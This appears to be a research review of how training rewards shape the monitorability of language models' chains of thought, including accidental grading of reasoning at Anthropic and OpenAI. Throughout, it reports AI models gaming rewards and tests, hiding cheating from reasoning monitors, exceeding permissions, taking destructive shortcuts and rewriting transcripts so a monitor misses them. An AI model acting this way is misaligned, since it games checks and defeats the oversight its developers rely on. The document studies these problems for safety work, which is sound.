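| Answer only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Answer + monitor's approval | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Answer + monitor's approval + link between reasoning and output | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

In the first two tasks, seeking the monitor's approval raised coverage but lowered the monitor's accuracy. Reasoning can therefore look clear and complete without showing how the model reached its answer. The last row is for a repair described below.

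Length penalties also act on the text of the reasoning. In a longer version of the paper, Anwar and colleagues trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B with a length penalty that applied only to correct answers. The median length fell from 886 to 256 tokens, and accuracy on hard science questions barely changed, from 45% to 46%. On a scale from 0 to 1, legibility went from 0.97 to 0.96, but coverage fell from 0.89 to 0.74. The accuracy and token counts for SWAP and ATTNPO don't measure coverage, so they could not show such a loss.

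### How an answer reward reaches the reasoning

Even if a developer avoids these problems by never scoring the reasoning, training on answers still changes it, as the safety experiments with TARS suggested. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can happen.

Training on a model's answers can also change its reasoning in two ways. First, the same parameters produce both, so a model that learns to keep something out of its answers may also keep it out of its reasoning. Second, GRPO assigns the reasoning the same advantage as the answer, so if innocent-looking reasoning tends to precede high-scoring answers, training makes such reasoning more likely.

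Developers can block the first route by using separate models for the reasoning and the answer, so that the two share no parameters. They can block the second by applying a penalty on the answer only to the answer's tokens, while still applying the reward for solving the task to the reasoning as well. SEAR separated the two kinds of token in a similar way.

An answer reward can also teach a model to bypass its written reasoning. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, distinguish two paths that information can take from the question to the answer, one through the written reasoning and one direct. The direct path exists because a model can draw on the question again while it writes the answer.

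In one experiment, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on arithmetic questions that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. The model learned to copy the guess, but its reasoning seldom mentioned it. The researchers then changed the guess in either the question or the reasoning and measured how far the answer probabilities moved. If the shifts are K_q and K_r, the comparison is

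$$\frac{K_r - K_q}{K_r + K_q}$$

If changing the question produced a shift of 0.6 and changing the reasoning produced a shift of 0.2, the measure would be −0.5. During ordinary training the measure became increasingly negative, so the answer came to depend more on the question than on the reasoning.

In a second experiment, researchers rewarded a model for repairing programs so that they passed visible tests. The pass rate on those tests approached 100%, but on hidden tests it levelled off at about 32%, because the model often wrote programs that just listed the expected outputs. The model almost never mentioned this in its reasoning, although no reward had discouraged such mentions.

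Jia and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the parameter update while keeping the rewards the same. In their most consistent method, only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the update. The model still listed expected outputs, but its reasoning now often showed this. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary mathematics and later tested it with misleading hints. It followed wrong hints about as often as a normally trained model, and in about 90% of those cases its reasoning contained the hint. For the normally trained model, that share fell during training.

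Even an accurate answer reward does not ensure that the reasoning matters. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on 40 kinds of puzzle. To measure how much the answer depended on the reasoning, they cut the reasoning off at every point and checked how the probability of the final answer changed. They also measured sufficiency, meaning whether a second model gives the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question.

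Dependence on the reasoning fell in 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell in 17. Both rose reliably only in tasks where training improved accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Where both ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. The model probably didn't need written reasoning for those tasks, so rewarding correct answers did not favour informative reasoning. This limits how far the result applies to hard problems that a model cannot solve without written reasoning.

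### Faulty answer rewards and 18% detection

Yan and Hewitt tested what happens when training rewards answers for something other than what the model was instructed to do, and neither rewards nor penalises the reasoning. They trained three models, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and one from Nvidia's Nemotron family, on three tasks. For each model and task, they trained one copy with a correct reward and another with a faulty one.

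In the length task, the instructions set a word limit, but the model received the faulty reward for exceeding it. In the judging task, the model had to compare two responses fairly, but it received the faulty reward for preferring the one from Google's Gemini. In the programming task, it received the faulty reward for writing programs that passed some of the tests but failed others.

By the end of training, 87% of attempts by the models with faulty rewards did what those rewards encouraged, compared with 5% for the models with correct rewards. A monitor that read the instructions and the reasoning flagged only 18% of these attempts. In the length task, for example, a model could plan in its reasoning to stay within the limit and then write a response three times that long. In some programming runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

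A stronger monitor helped only a little. It did not help in the judging task, because the reasoning there rarely mentioned the preference for Gemini. Yan and Hewitt suggest that a model mostly reasons about its instructions while training separately teaches it what earns the reward.

When the researchers removed the word limit from the instructions, monitorability fell further for two of the three models, so the open contradiction between the instructions and the reward probably didn't cause the earlier drop in those two. Monitorability rose for the third, gpt-oss-120B, which listed so many topics in its reasoning that the monitor could expect a long response.

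The reasoning still influenced the answers. When the researchers gave untrained models the reasoning from the length task, the models exceeded the word limit in 85% to 93% of cases, even though the monitor usually found nothing wrong with that reasoning. A test of whether reasoning affects the answer can therefore give a good result when monitorability is poor.

The researchers' remedy is to tell the model what the reward seems to favour. After a first training run, another language model reads sampled outputs and their rewards and proposes eight descriptions of the reward. The researchers keep the description that most raises an untrained model's reward when added to its instructions. They then restart training from the beginning, with the description shown for half of the attempts at each question. The update treats every attempt as if the description had not been shown, so the model learns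 to state the aim without being told it.

The table shows results averaged over the three models. The monitorability score is the share of attempts by the faulty-reward model that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of attempts by the correct-reward model that it does not flag. A monitor that decided by coin toss would score 0.25.

| Task | Attempts exploiting the faulty reward (%) | The same, after description training (%) | Monitorability | Monitorability, after description training |
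|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100 | 78 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Judging | 98 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Programming | 62 | 60 | 0.17 | 0.82 |

The monitor now flagged 85% of the attempts that exploited the reward, up from 18%. A second score rose less, from 0.13 to 0.37. It also counts as an error any flag on an attempt where a faulty-reward model did not exploit the reward. False alarms became more common for correctly trained models too, especially in the judging task. According to the description, the reward in that task favoured a tie regardless of quality, and the monitor treated reasoning along those lines as a sign of cheating.

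Description training mostly makes the exploitation visible and leaves it in place. The descriptions may be more useful to the developer than to the model. From one description, a developer could learn that the programming reward is "effectively inverted relative to the stated intent" and fix it before training again.

The low detection rate probably overstates the problem for harder kinds of misconduct. A model needs little planning to write too much or prefer a brand name, so it can do either without reasoning about it. The pattern still held across three models and three tasks, with three runs of each, which is strong evidence that leaving the reasoning unscored does not keep it informative.

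### A penalty for drifting from the original model

GRPO as *DeepSeekMath* introduced it also contains a less obvious reward on reasoning. The penalty for drifting away from a reference copy, often called a KL penalty, normally covers every token, including those in the chain of thought. On average, it has the same effect as giving each token an extra reward of

$$-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far})}$$

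where π_ref is the reference copy and β sets the strength. With β at 0.02, a passage whose log-probability has risen by 30 since the start of training costs 0.6. If the original model rarely wrote about exploiting tests, writing about it becomes expensive. The model also pays for the exploit in its answer, but it can avoid the cost in its reasoning by continuing to write what the original model would have written.

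Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute observed this effect in preliminary work in 2026. They trained the 32-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 on programming problems it could almost never solve. The instructions described ways to cheat the tests and asked the model not to use them. It learned to cheat with or without the KL penalty, but in all three pairs of runs its reasoning matched its behaviour less often with the penalty. A Qwen model of the same size often cheated without saying so even with no KL penalty, and almost always did so with one.

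Applying the drift penalty only to the answer tokens roughly halved the mismatch between reasoning and behaviour. The result is tentative because the cheats were few and simple, and because a language model judged whether the reasoning matched the behaviour. In terms of the three classes, the drift penalty conflicted with the answer reward, even though nobody had chosen to score the reasoning. A developer who reports that training put no pressure on the chain of thought would need to say whether the training included such a penalty.

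### When ordinary training makes reasoning more informative

Training on answers can also raise monitorability. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, using rewards for accuracy and format only. They then added hints to test questions and measured how well a monitor could tell from the reasoning whether a hint had affected the answer. As in the table above, the score is the monitor's success rate when the hint had affected the answer multiplied by its success rate when it had not.

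Most of the improvement in monitorability came in the first 300 of 800 training steps. The best score in that period was 0.17 above the starting point for models trained on instruction-following tasks, 0.11 for mathematics or programming and 0.06 for science. Later training added at most 0.09 and lowered the score by 0.04 for mathematics. These figures are somewhat biased towards showing a gain, because they compare the starting model with the best of several later checkpoints. Monitorability fell in some cases, for example when the larger model was trained on science and tested on programming.

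More accurate models were not consistently easier to monitor. The difficulty of the training problems mattered more. The smaller model averaged 0.39 after training on easy mathematics problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that rewards on hard problems were too rare for the model to develop consistent patterns of reasoning. Allowing longer responses during training also lowered the average, from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.29 with 8,192.

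The gains coincided with more predictable responses and more attention to the question, while attention from the answer to the reasoning tended to fall. A model that attends closely to its instructions may mention a hint because it repeats much of what it reads. That would raise its score on these tests, but it wouldn't help a monitor find a shortcut that the question doesn't mention.

Xiong and colleagues used rewards that matched the task and tested for hints placed in the question. Yan and Hewitt used rewards that contradicted the task, and did not tell the model or the monitor in the instructions what the reward favoured. This difference may explain much of the contrast between their results. Training on answers seems safer for monitorability when the answer reward is correct, but Yu and colleagues measured falls in monitorability even with a correct reward.

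### Rewarding a link between reasoning and output

A developer can also score whether the reasoning matches the output instead of whether it looks innocent. Anwar and colleagues gave a reward of +1 when the monitor correctly judged whether the model had cheated and −1 when it judged wrongly, so cheating openly earned more than cheating with misleading reasoning. This reward kept the monitor accurate in the programming and mathematics tasks and held cheating near zero in most of the mathematics runs. However, it requires the developer to know which attempts cheated, and a developer who knew that could also have corrected the answer reward.

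Their main proposal avoids this requirement. It rewards reasoning z that makes its own output o more predictable than the reasoning from other attempts at the same question x does:

$$\hat I_i = \log \pi(o_i \mid z_i, x) - \log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi(o_i \mid z_k, x)$$

Suppose there are four attempts. The first output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the reasoning from the other three attempts. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98, before scaling. If the output were equally likely after all four sets of reasoning, the reward would be zero.

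When the researchers added this to the answer reward and the monitor's approval, monitor accuracy stayed high. The programming model stopped cheating, the mathematics model never started, and cheating in the Lean task fell but did not disappear. A likely reason is that a model can rarely earn all three rewards by cheating, because reasoning that predicts a cheating answer tends to reveal the cheating, and the monitor then withholds its approval.

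With a correct answer reward and no monitor, the method could lower the share of right answers unless the researchers tuned it carefully. It also made the monitor miss fewer cheats but raise more false alarms. A high score does not guarantee monitorability, because reasoning can predict an output without revealing the particular fact that a monitor needs.

The same reward can repair some damage afterwards. Anwar and colleagues further trained a programming model that had learned to cheat undetected, using this reward and a penalty for changing its outputs too much. With the weakest penalty, monitor accuracy recovered to about 79%, as high as before the original training. For the model with shortened reasoning, the further training raised coverage from 0.74 to 0.86 but increased the median length from 256 to 598 tokens.

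Other attempts to reward faithful reasoning have done less well. *Why2Speak* (2026) rewarded a model when its behaviour depended on its reasoning, and found no measurable improvement over an answer reward or the untrained model. The reward could not distinguish whether the behaviour depended on the content of the reasoning or only on its presence. Results also varied more between repeated runs than between rewards, so findings from studies that report a single run may be unreliable.

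*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found that training with equal rewards for correctness and faithfulness often left a model worse at both than before. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Training for accuracy alone made the reasoning disagree with the answer more often, and a reward for agreement corrected this. But when the researchers also trained on misleading captions to make the models more robust, training became unstable and the models could end up relying on shortcuts.

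Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tried a small penalty for reasoning that did not match the model's behaviour. Successful cheating earned 4 points, and mismatched reasoning received a penalty of 0.5 points. The reasoning then described the cheating, even with the KL penalty in place. But the model still cheated, and it behaved worse on separate tests of misconduct than the model whose reasoning had left the cheating out. The researchers suggest that reasoning openly about cheating may make the habit more ingrained.

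## What happened when reasoning was graded in the training of released models

Researchers ran the experiments above on models that nobody planned to release. The usual policy for released models is to leave reasoning unscored. DeepSeek kept step scores out of R1's training because they did not help enough to justify the resources they required. OpenAI and Anthropic have the further reason that they check their models' reasoning for signs of misconduct. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that OpenAI aims to avoid "strong optimization pressure" on chains of thought, which does not rule out weak pressure. Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview that it does not train against monitors that read reasoning, with two exceptions. One was the use of filters with access to the reasoning to help select examples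 for the model to imitate, and the other was a mistake.

OpenAI has made the same kind of mistake. A large model trains on many tasks, and for each one, code passes a record of the attempt to a program or a grader (a language model that returns a score). If the record includes the chain of thought, the reasoning can change the reward even though nobody designed a reward for individual steps. The grader can then lower the score of the whole attempt because of one sentence in the reasoning.

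### Anthropic's three incidents

In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from misaligned AI, counts three such incidents at Anthropic. The first, in training Claude Opus 4, seems to have come from unclear priorities about whether to keep reasoning away from the scoring. The second was a technical error in training Claude Opus 4.6. It exposed the reasoning to the scoring in fewer than 0.01% of samples, but most of these came near the end of training, where they may have had more influence.

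The third incident was much larger. An error gave the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. Anthropic traced the error to tasks involving graphical interfaces, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases the reasoning also reached preference models, which score how good a response seems. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gives the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview.

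The reasoning could have changed the reward in 8% of episodes, but it may have done so in far fewer, because the extra text would not affect a program that only checks a number in a spreadsheet. It is more likely to affect a preference model's score.

Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, or to keep a secret while it works. In the SHADE-Arena test, a model must complete a hidden side task alongside its assigned one. In transcripts with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded undetected about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. In a second test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved the problems just as well. It was therefore not hiding useful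 information in its choice of words, at least in mathematics. This test cannot detect reasoning that the model never wrote down.

Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found that, in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, it suspected it was being tested but didn't mention this in its reasoning. No evidence links these unwritten suspicions to the training error. Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessors, which could explain both the suspicions and the SHADE-Arena result. Separating the two possible causes would require comparing the model with a copy trained without the error.

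The larger error should have been easy to find. Redwood Research suggests inspecting the exact input to the reward code for 100 random attempts. If 8% of attempts have the fault, the chance of seeing at least one is

$$1 - 0.92^{100} \approx 99.98\%$$

For the earlier error, which affected 0.01% of attempts, the chance is only about 1%. An automatic check could cover far more attempts by changing only the reasoning in a finished attempt, scoring it again and seeing whether the reward changes. Redwood Research guesses, from outside the company, that a reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

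The consequences for Anthropic's safety case were limited because the company did not rely much on readable reasoning. Anthropic writes that it has "little confidence" that any leading model's reasoning text fully shows how the model reasons. It claims only that if a topic is missing from the text, the model is probably not doing long, step-by-step reasoning about it.

In the same essay, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward, but OpenAI soon disclosed that the reasoning had affected the reward.

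### OpenAI's graders

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had been able to read the chain of thought during parts of the training of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI discovered this after it built a system to detect such exposure automatically and ran it on past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts.

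OpenAI showed a draft of its investigation to outside reviewers and added information that they said was missing. Their assessment is Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. It describes three kinds of evidence that the damage was small:

- The grader gave similar scores with and without access to the reasoning. The two versions agreed about as often as two graders that could not see the reasoning and had slightly different instructions.
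- OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training.
- In separate experiments, OpenAI graded reasoning on purpose and looked for changes in several of its properties, such as how confident it sounded. The amounts of training it tried did not produce substantial changes. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models.

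Redwood Research calls the first two results moderately strong evidence, because they rule out a large and easily measured effect. It estimates that OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern Redwood would otherwise have had about deploying these models.

The monitorability score comes from a set of tests in which a monitor answers questions about what the model did. In some tests, the model is given a hint, and the monitor judges whether the hint changed the model's answer. In others, the monitor identifies which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether it cheated on a programming task. As in the experiments with faulty rewards, the score falls if the monitor misses real cases or raises false alarms.

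The score can also fall because of a flaw in the test. Guan and colleagues describe an apparent drop late in the training of a leading model, in a test of whether it would underperform on purpose. In tests of this kind, the model answers each question 30 times with a hint and 30 times without. The original method kept every question on which the target behaviour was more common with the hint. But even if a hint has no effect, chance alone will produce such a difference on up to half of the questions. On those questions the hint had no influence for the reasoning to reveal, but the monitor is still scored as having missed it.

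The revised method uses 60% of the answers to decide whether the hint had a clear effect, and calculates the score from the other 40%. For example, if the first set shows a model giving the hinted answer 5 of 18 times without the hint and 7 of 18 times with it, the difference is 11 percentage points. The method requires about 31, so it excludes the question. When the researchers applied this rule to the training run, too few questions remained after step 600 to report a score. The drop in the score had been noise, but there was no evidence that the score was stable in that period either.

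### How a rare statement could disappear

An average score can stay level while one kind of statement vanishes. Redwood Research describes a hypothetical case in which GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions a misaligned goal, such as gaining power, in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected grader scored. The grader gives those attempts a lower reward and is not influenced by the reasoning anywhere else. The share of all attempts with a penalty for such a statement is then

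$$0.015 \times 0.001 = 0.000015$$

or 15 in a million. The review prints this product as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high.

Fifteen in a million can still be a lot of training. The review guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, which would make this share 150 million tokens. If an attempt averaged 10,000 tokens, mentioning the goal would have lowered the reward in 15,000 attempts. Redwood Research argues that even a tiny fraction of such a run could exceed the reinforcement learning in almost all published research on how quickly monitorability declines. The corrected product weakens this argument but does not refute it.

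The other 98.5% of attempts would not necessarily undo the penalty's effect. If mentioning the goal makes no difference to the reward in those attempts, training on them would not, on average, make the model more or less likely to mention it, so the penalty would be the only consistent influence.

The size of the penalty may not matter much either. Suppose eight attempts at a question would all score 1, but the grader gives one of them 0.9 because of a sentence in its reasoning. GRPO divides each score's distance from the group average by the spread of the group's scores, so that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if the grader had given it 0. Redwood Research assumes that the effect of training shrinks in proportion to the grader's influence on the reward. That should hold for the basic update rule with small steps, but it can fail under GRPO when the other scores in a group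 are equal.

OpenAI's comparison of graders could easily miss an influence this rare. If two graders that cannot see the reasoning disagree on 3% of attempts because their instructions differ, a further 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning would be hard to notice. If the same guess about the size of the run is right, that 1% would mean the reasoning changed the reward for attempts totaling 1.5 billion tokens. The review recommends a more precise measure, the average difference between scores given with and without the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward.

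The loss would also be hard to detect with ordinary testing. If a model makes a certain statement in 0.1% of attempts, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 attempts will contain no example of it. A developer would need about 47,000 attempts from each of two models to tell a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. In its monitorability tests, OpenAI excludes results on cheating and similar behaviour that rest on fewer than three cases, which keeps noise out of the score but also excludes the rarest behaviour.

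Redwood Research estimates about a 3% chance that the grading suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals, or something similarly concerning. OpenAI staff told the reviewers that they thought this was unlikely but could not share their reasons. The staff may have read enough attempts, or had models read them, to know that such statements appeared in fewer than one in a thousand attempts.

Even in this scenario, a monitor would probably still catch a harmful action, because the model would write about the action while carrying it out. But the developer would lose earlier evidence about the model's goals. The model might also misbehave in small ways that need no written planning, and models trained on its outputs could inherit the problem.

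Whether the investigation is convincing also depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. According to the review, it is very reasonable if the missing details would support the company's conclusion, but "absolutely not convincing" if OpenAI chose what to report to reassure readers. One missing detail is the scale of the training run, which OpenAI left out because it is commercially sensitive.

### Before-and-after scores and one rerun

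A score taken before and after the affected training mixes two effects:

$$\text{change in score} = \text{effect of the grading} + \text{effect of all other training}$$

An unchanged score does not show that the grading was harmless, because the other training may have raised monitorability. Xiong and colleagues found that ordinary training on answers often did so at first. If the other training raised the score by 0.05 and the grading lowered it by 0.05, the score would stay the same. A fall in the score does not show that the grading was harmful either, because Yu and colleagues saw monitorability fall under a reward for correct answers.

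To isolate the effect of grading the reasoning, a developer can do a control run, which repeats the training with the same tasks and settings but hides the reasoning from the grader, and then compare the two models. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4 Instant, and Redwood Research reports that the monitorability score was unaffected. OpenAI did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the evidence for that model is the level score, the comparison of graders and the separate experiments.

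The rerun is the best single piece of evidence about GPT-5.4 Instant, but it is weaker evidence about GPT-5.4 Thinking, whose training may have differed in length, tasks and the amount of reasoning. It also can't reveal changes that the score doesn't capture. If the grading had removed a statement that appeared once in a thousand attempts, the original and the rerun could have the same score. In Anwar and colleagues' mathematics experiments, runs that differed only in their random seed ended with very different monitorability, so one rerun can't show how much the results normally vary.

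Another result suggests that the grading did not teach GPT-5.4 Thinking to control its reasoning. Researchers test this ability, called controllability, by giving a model instructions about its reasoning, such as to explain a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in 0.3% of cases when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long, compared with 0.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Thinking. This does not rule out the rarer kind of damage, because a model can lose the habit of mentioning one topic without being able to follow arbitrary instructions about its reasoning.

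### A larger fall without direct grading

The clearest fall in monitorability came in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a substantial decrease compared with earlier models, although OpenAI is "fairly confident" that grading did not put significant direct pressure on the model's reasoning.

Much of the decrease came from shorter reasoning. GPT-6 Astra more often left its chain of thought empty or nearly empty, so the monitor had little to read. When OpenAI compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at similar lengths, the gap narrowed for long chains of thought and largely closed in several tests, but it remained in others. In a health test built around a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave grounds that looked unrelated to the opinion. In a programming test, Astra often described a way of cheating as ordinary code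 organisation, while Sol more openly described it as getting round a restriction. OpenAI does not regard this as proof of deliberate concealment.

Astra can also solve harder mathematics problems than Sol without a chain of thought. The UK AI Security Institute measured the difficulty of the problems each model could solve this way by how long they would take a person. The figure was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. A model with this ability has less need to write down its reasoning, whether or not a penalty discourages it from doing so.

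Controllability also rose. With chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking came from longer texts, which are harder to control. Unlike in earlier models, this ability grew markedly during reinforcement learning. In September, OpenAI was still looking for the cause but was quite confident that changes in the model's architecture did not explain the difference.

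In November, a broader study from the company, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), found that both reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. Models that predict text better before reinforcement learning also tend to reason better without a chain of thought, and some architectural changes improve this ability too. Controllability and reasoning without a chain of thought are only indirect measures of monitorability, but the researchers conclude from them that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

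OpenAI's next release continued the trend. In a November summary quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company reported that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

The Astra results support a warning that Redwood Research gave after the OpenAI disclosure. Redwood said it is a mistake for activists or company staff to focus too much on keeping reasoning out of the reward, because other causes may do more damage than a small amount of accidental grading. One is the spillover from answer rewards to reasoning that Drori and colleagues demonstrated. Another is training new models to imitate the outputs of earlier ones. If an earlier model learned to leave something out of its reasoning, the new one can learn the same omission from examples that contain no trace of what is missing.

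According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview learned early in training from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to minimise harmful content in their reasoning. A penalty on unsafe reasoning steps can therefore influence later models even after the developer has stopped using it.

Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models write down noticeably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's did, and that the accidental exposures are not the main reason. Anthropic's models seem to distinguish only weakly between their reasoning and their answers, and sometimes reason in the answer. Training that makes answers look good would then affect the reasoning too. That assessment predates GPT-6 Astra, so the difference between the companies may have narrowed since.

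None of this shows that direct grading is safe. Astra had no control run either, and OpenAI can rule out causes only as far as its records and tests allow.

### Penalties for actions instead of reasoning

After early users inside Anthropic saw Mythos Preview exceed its permissions and take destructive shortcuts, the company added training tasks that provoke such behaviour and penalise it. Some of the tasks started at a point after the misconduct had happened, to teach the model to admit it and avoid making things worse. Anthropic gave no reward for completing the underlying work in these tasks, so that the model would gain nothing by hiding the same behaviour better.

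The earlier program-repair example supports this choice. There, an unmentioned edit to the tests had an advantage of +0.90, and an honest attempt that failed had −1.51. Suppose the developer removes the reward for passing the tests and subtracts 0.5 only when a judge detects an edit. The detected edit then has an advantage of −1.73, and the other three attempts, including the unmentioned edit and the honest failure, have +0.58 each. Training no longer favours the unmentioned edit over the honest failure, but it still doesn't discourage the unmentioned edit, because that would require a judge that could detect it.

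OpenAI monitors both Astra's reasoning and its actions. The company has said that it will not accept a decline in monitoring beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that a model is aligned, but the system card does not specify the limit.

Anthropic keeps its training monitors out of the reward, and one of its tests shows the risk of including them. The company took transcripts of reward hacking that its monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to be harder to detect. After a single rewrite, the monitor still rated every case as severe. After ten rounds of five versions each, in which the model could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, the monitor no longer rated about 40% of the cases as severe. Anthropic considers the longer test unrealistically hard because its models do not train against the monitor. Reinforcement learning with the monitor's verdict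 in the reward would give a model many more than fifty attempts.
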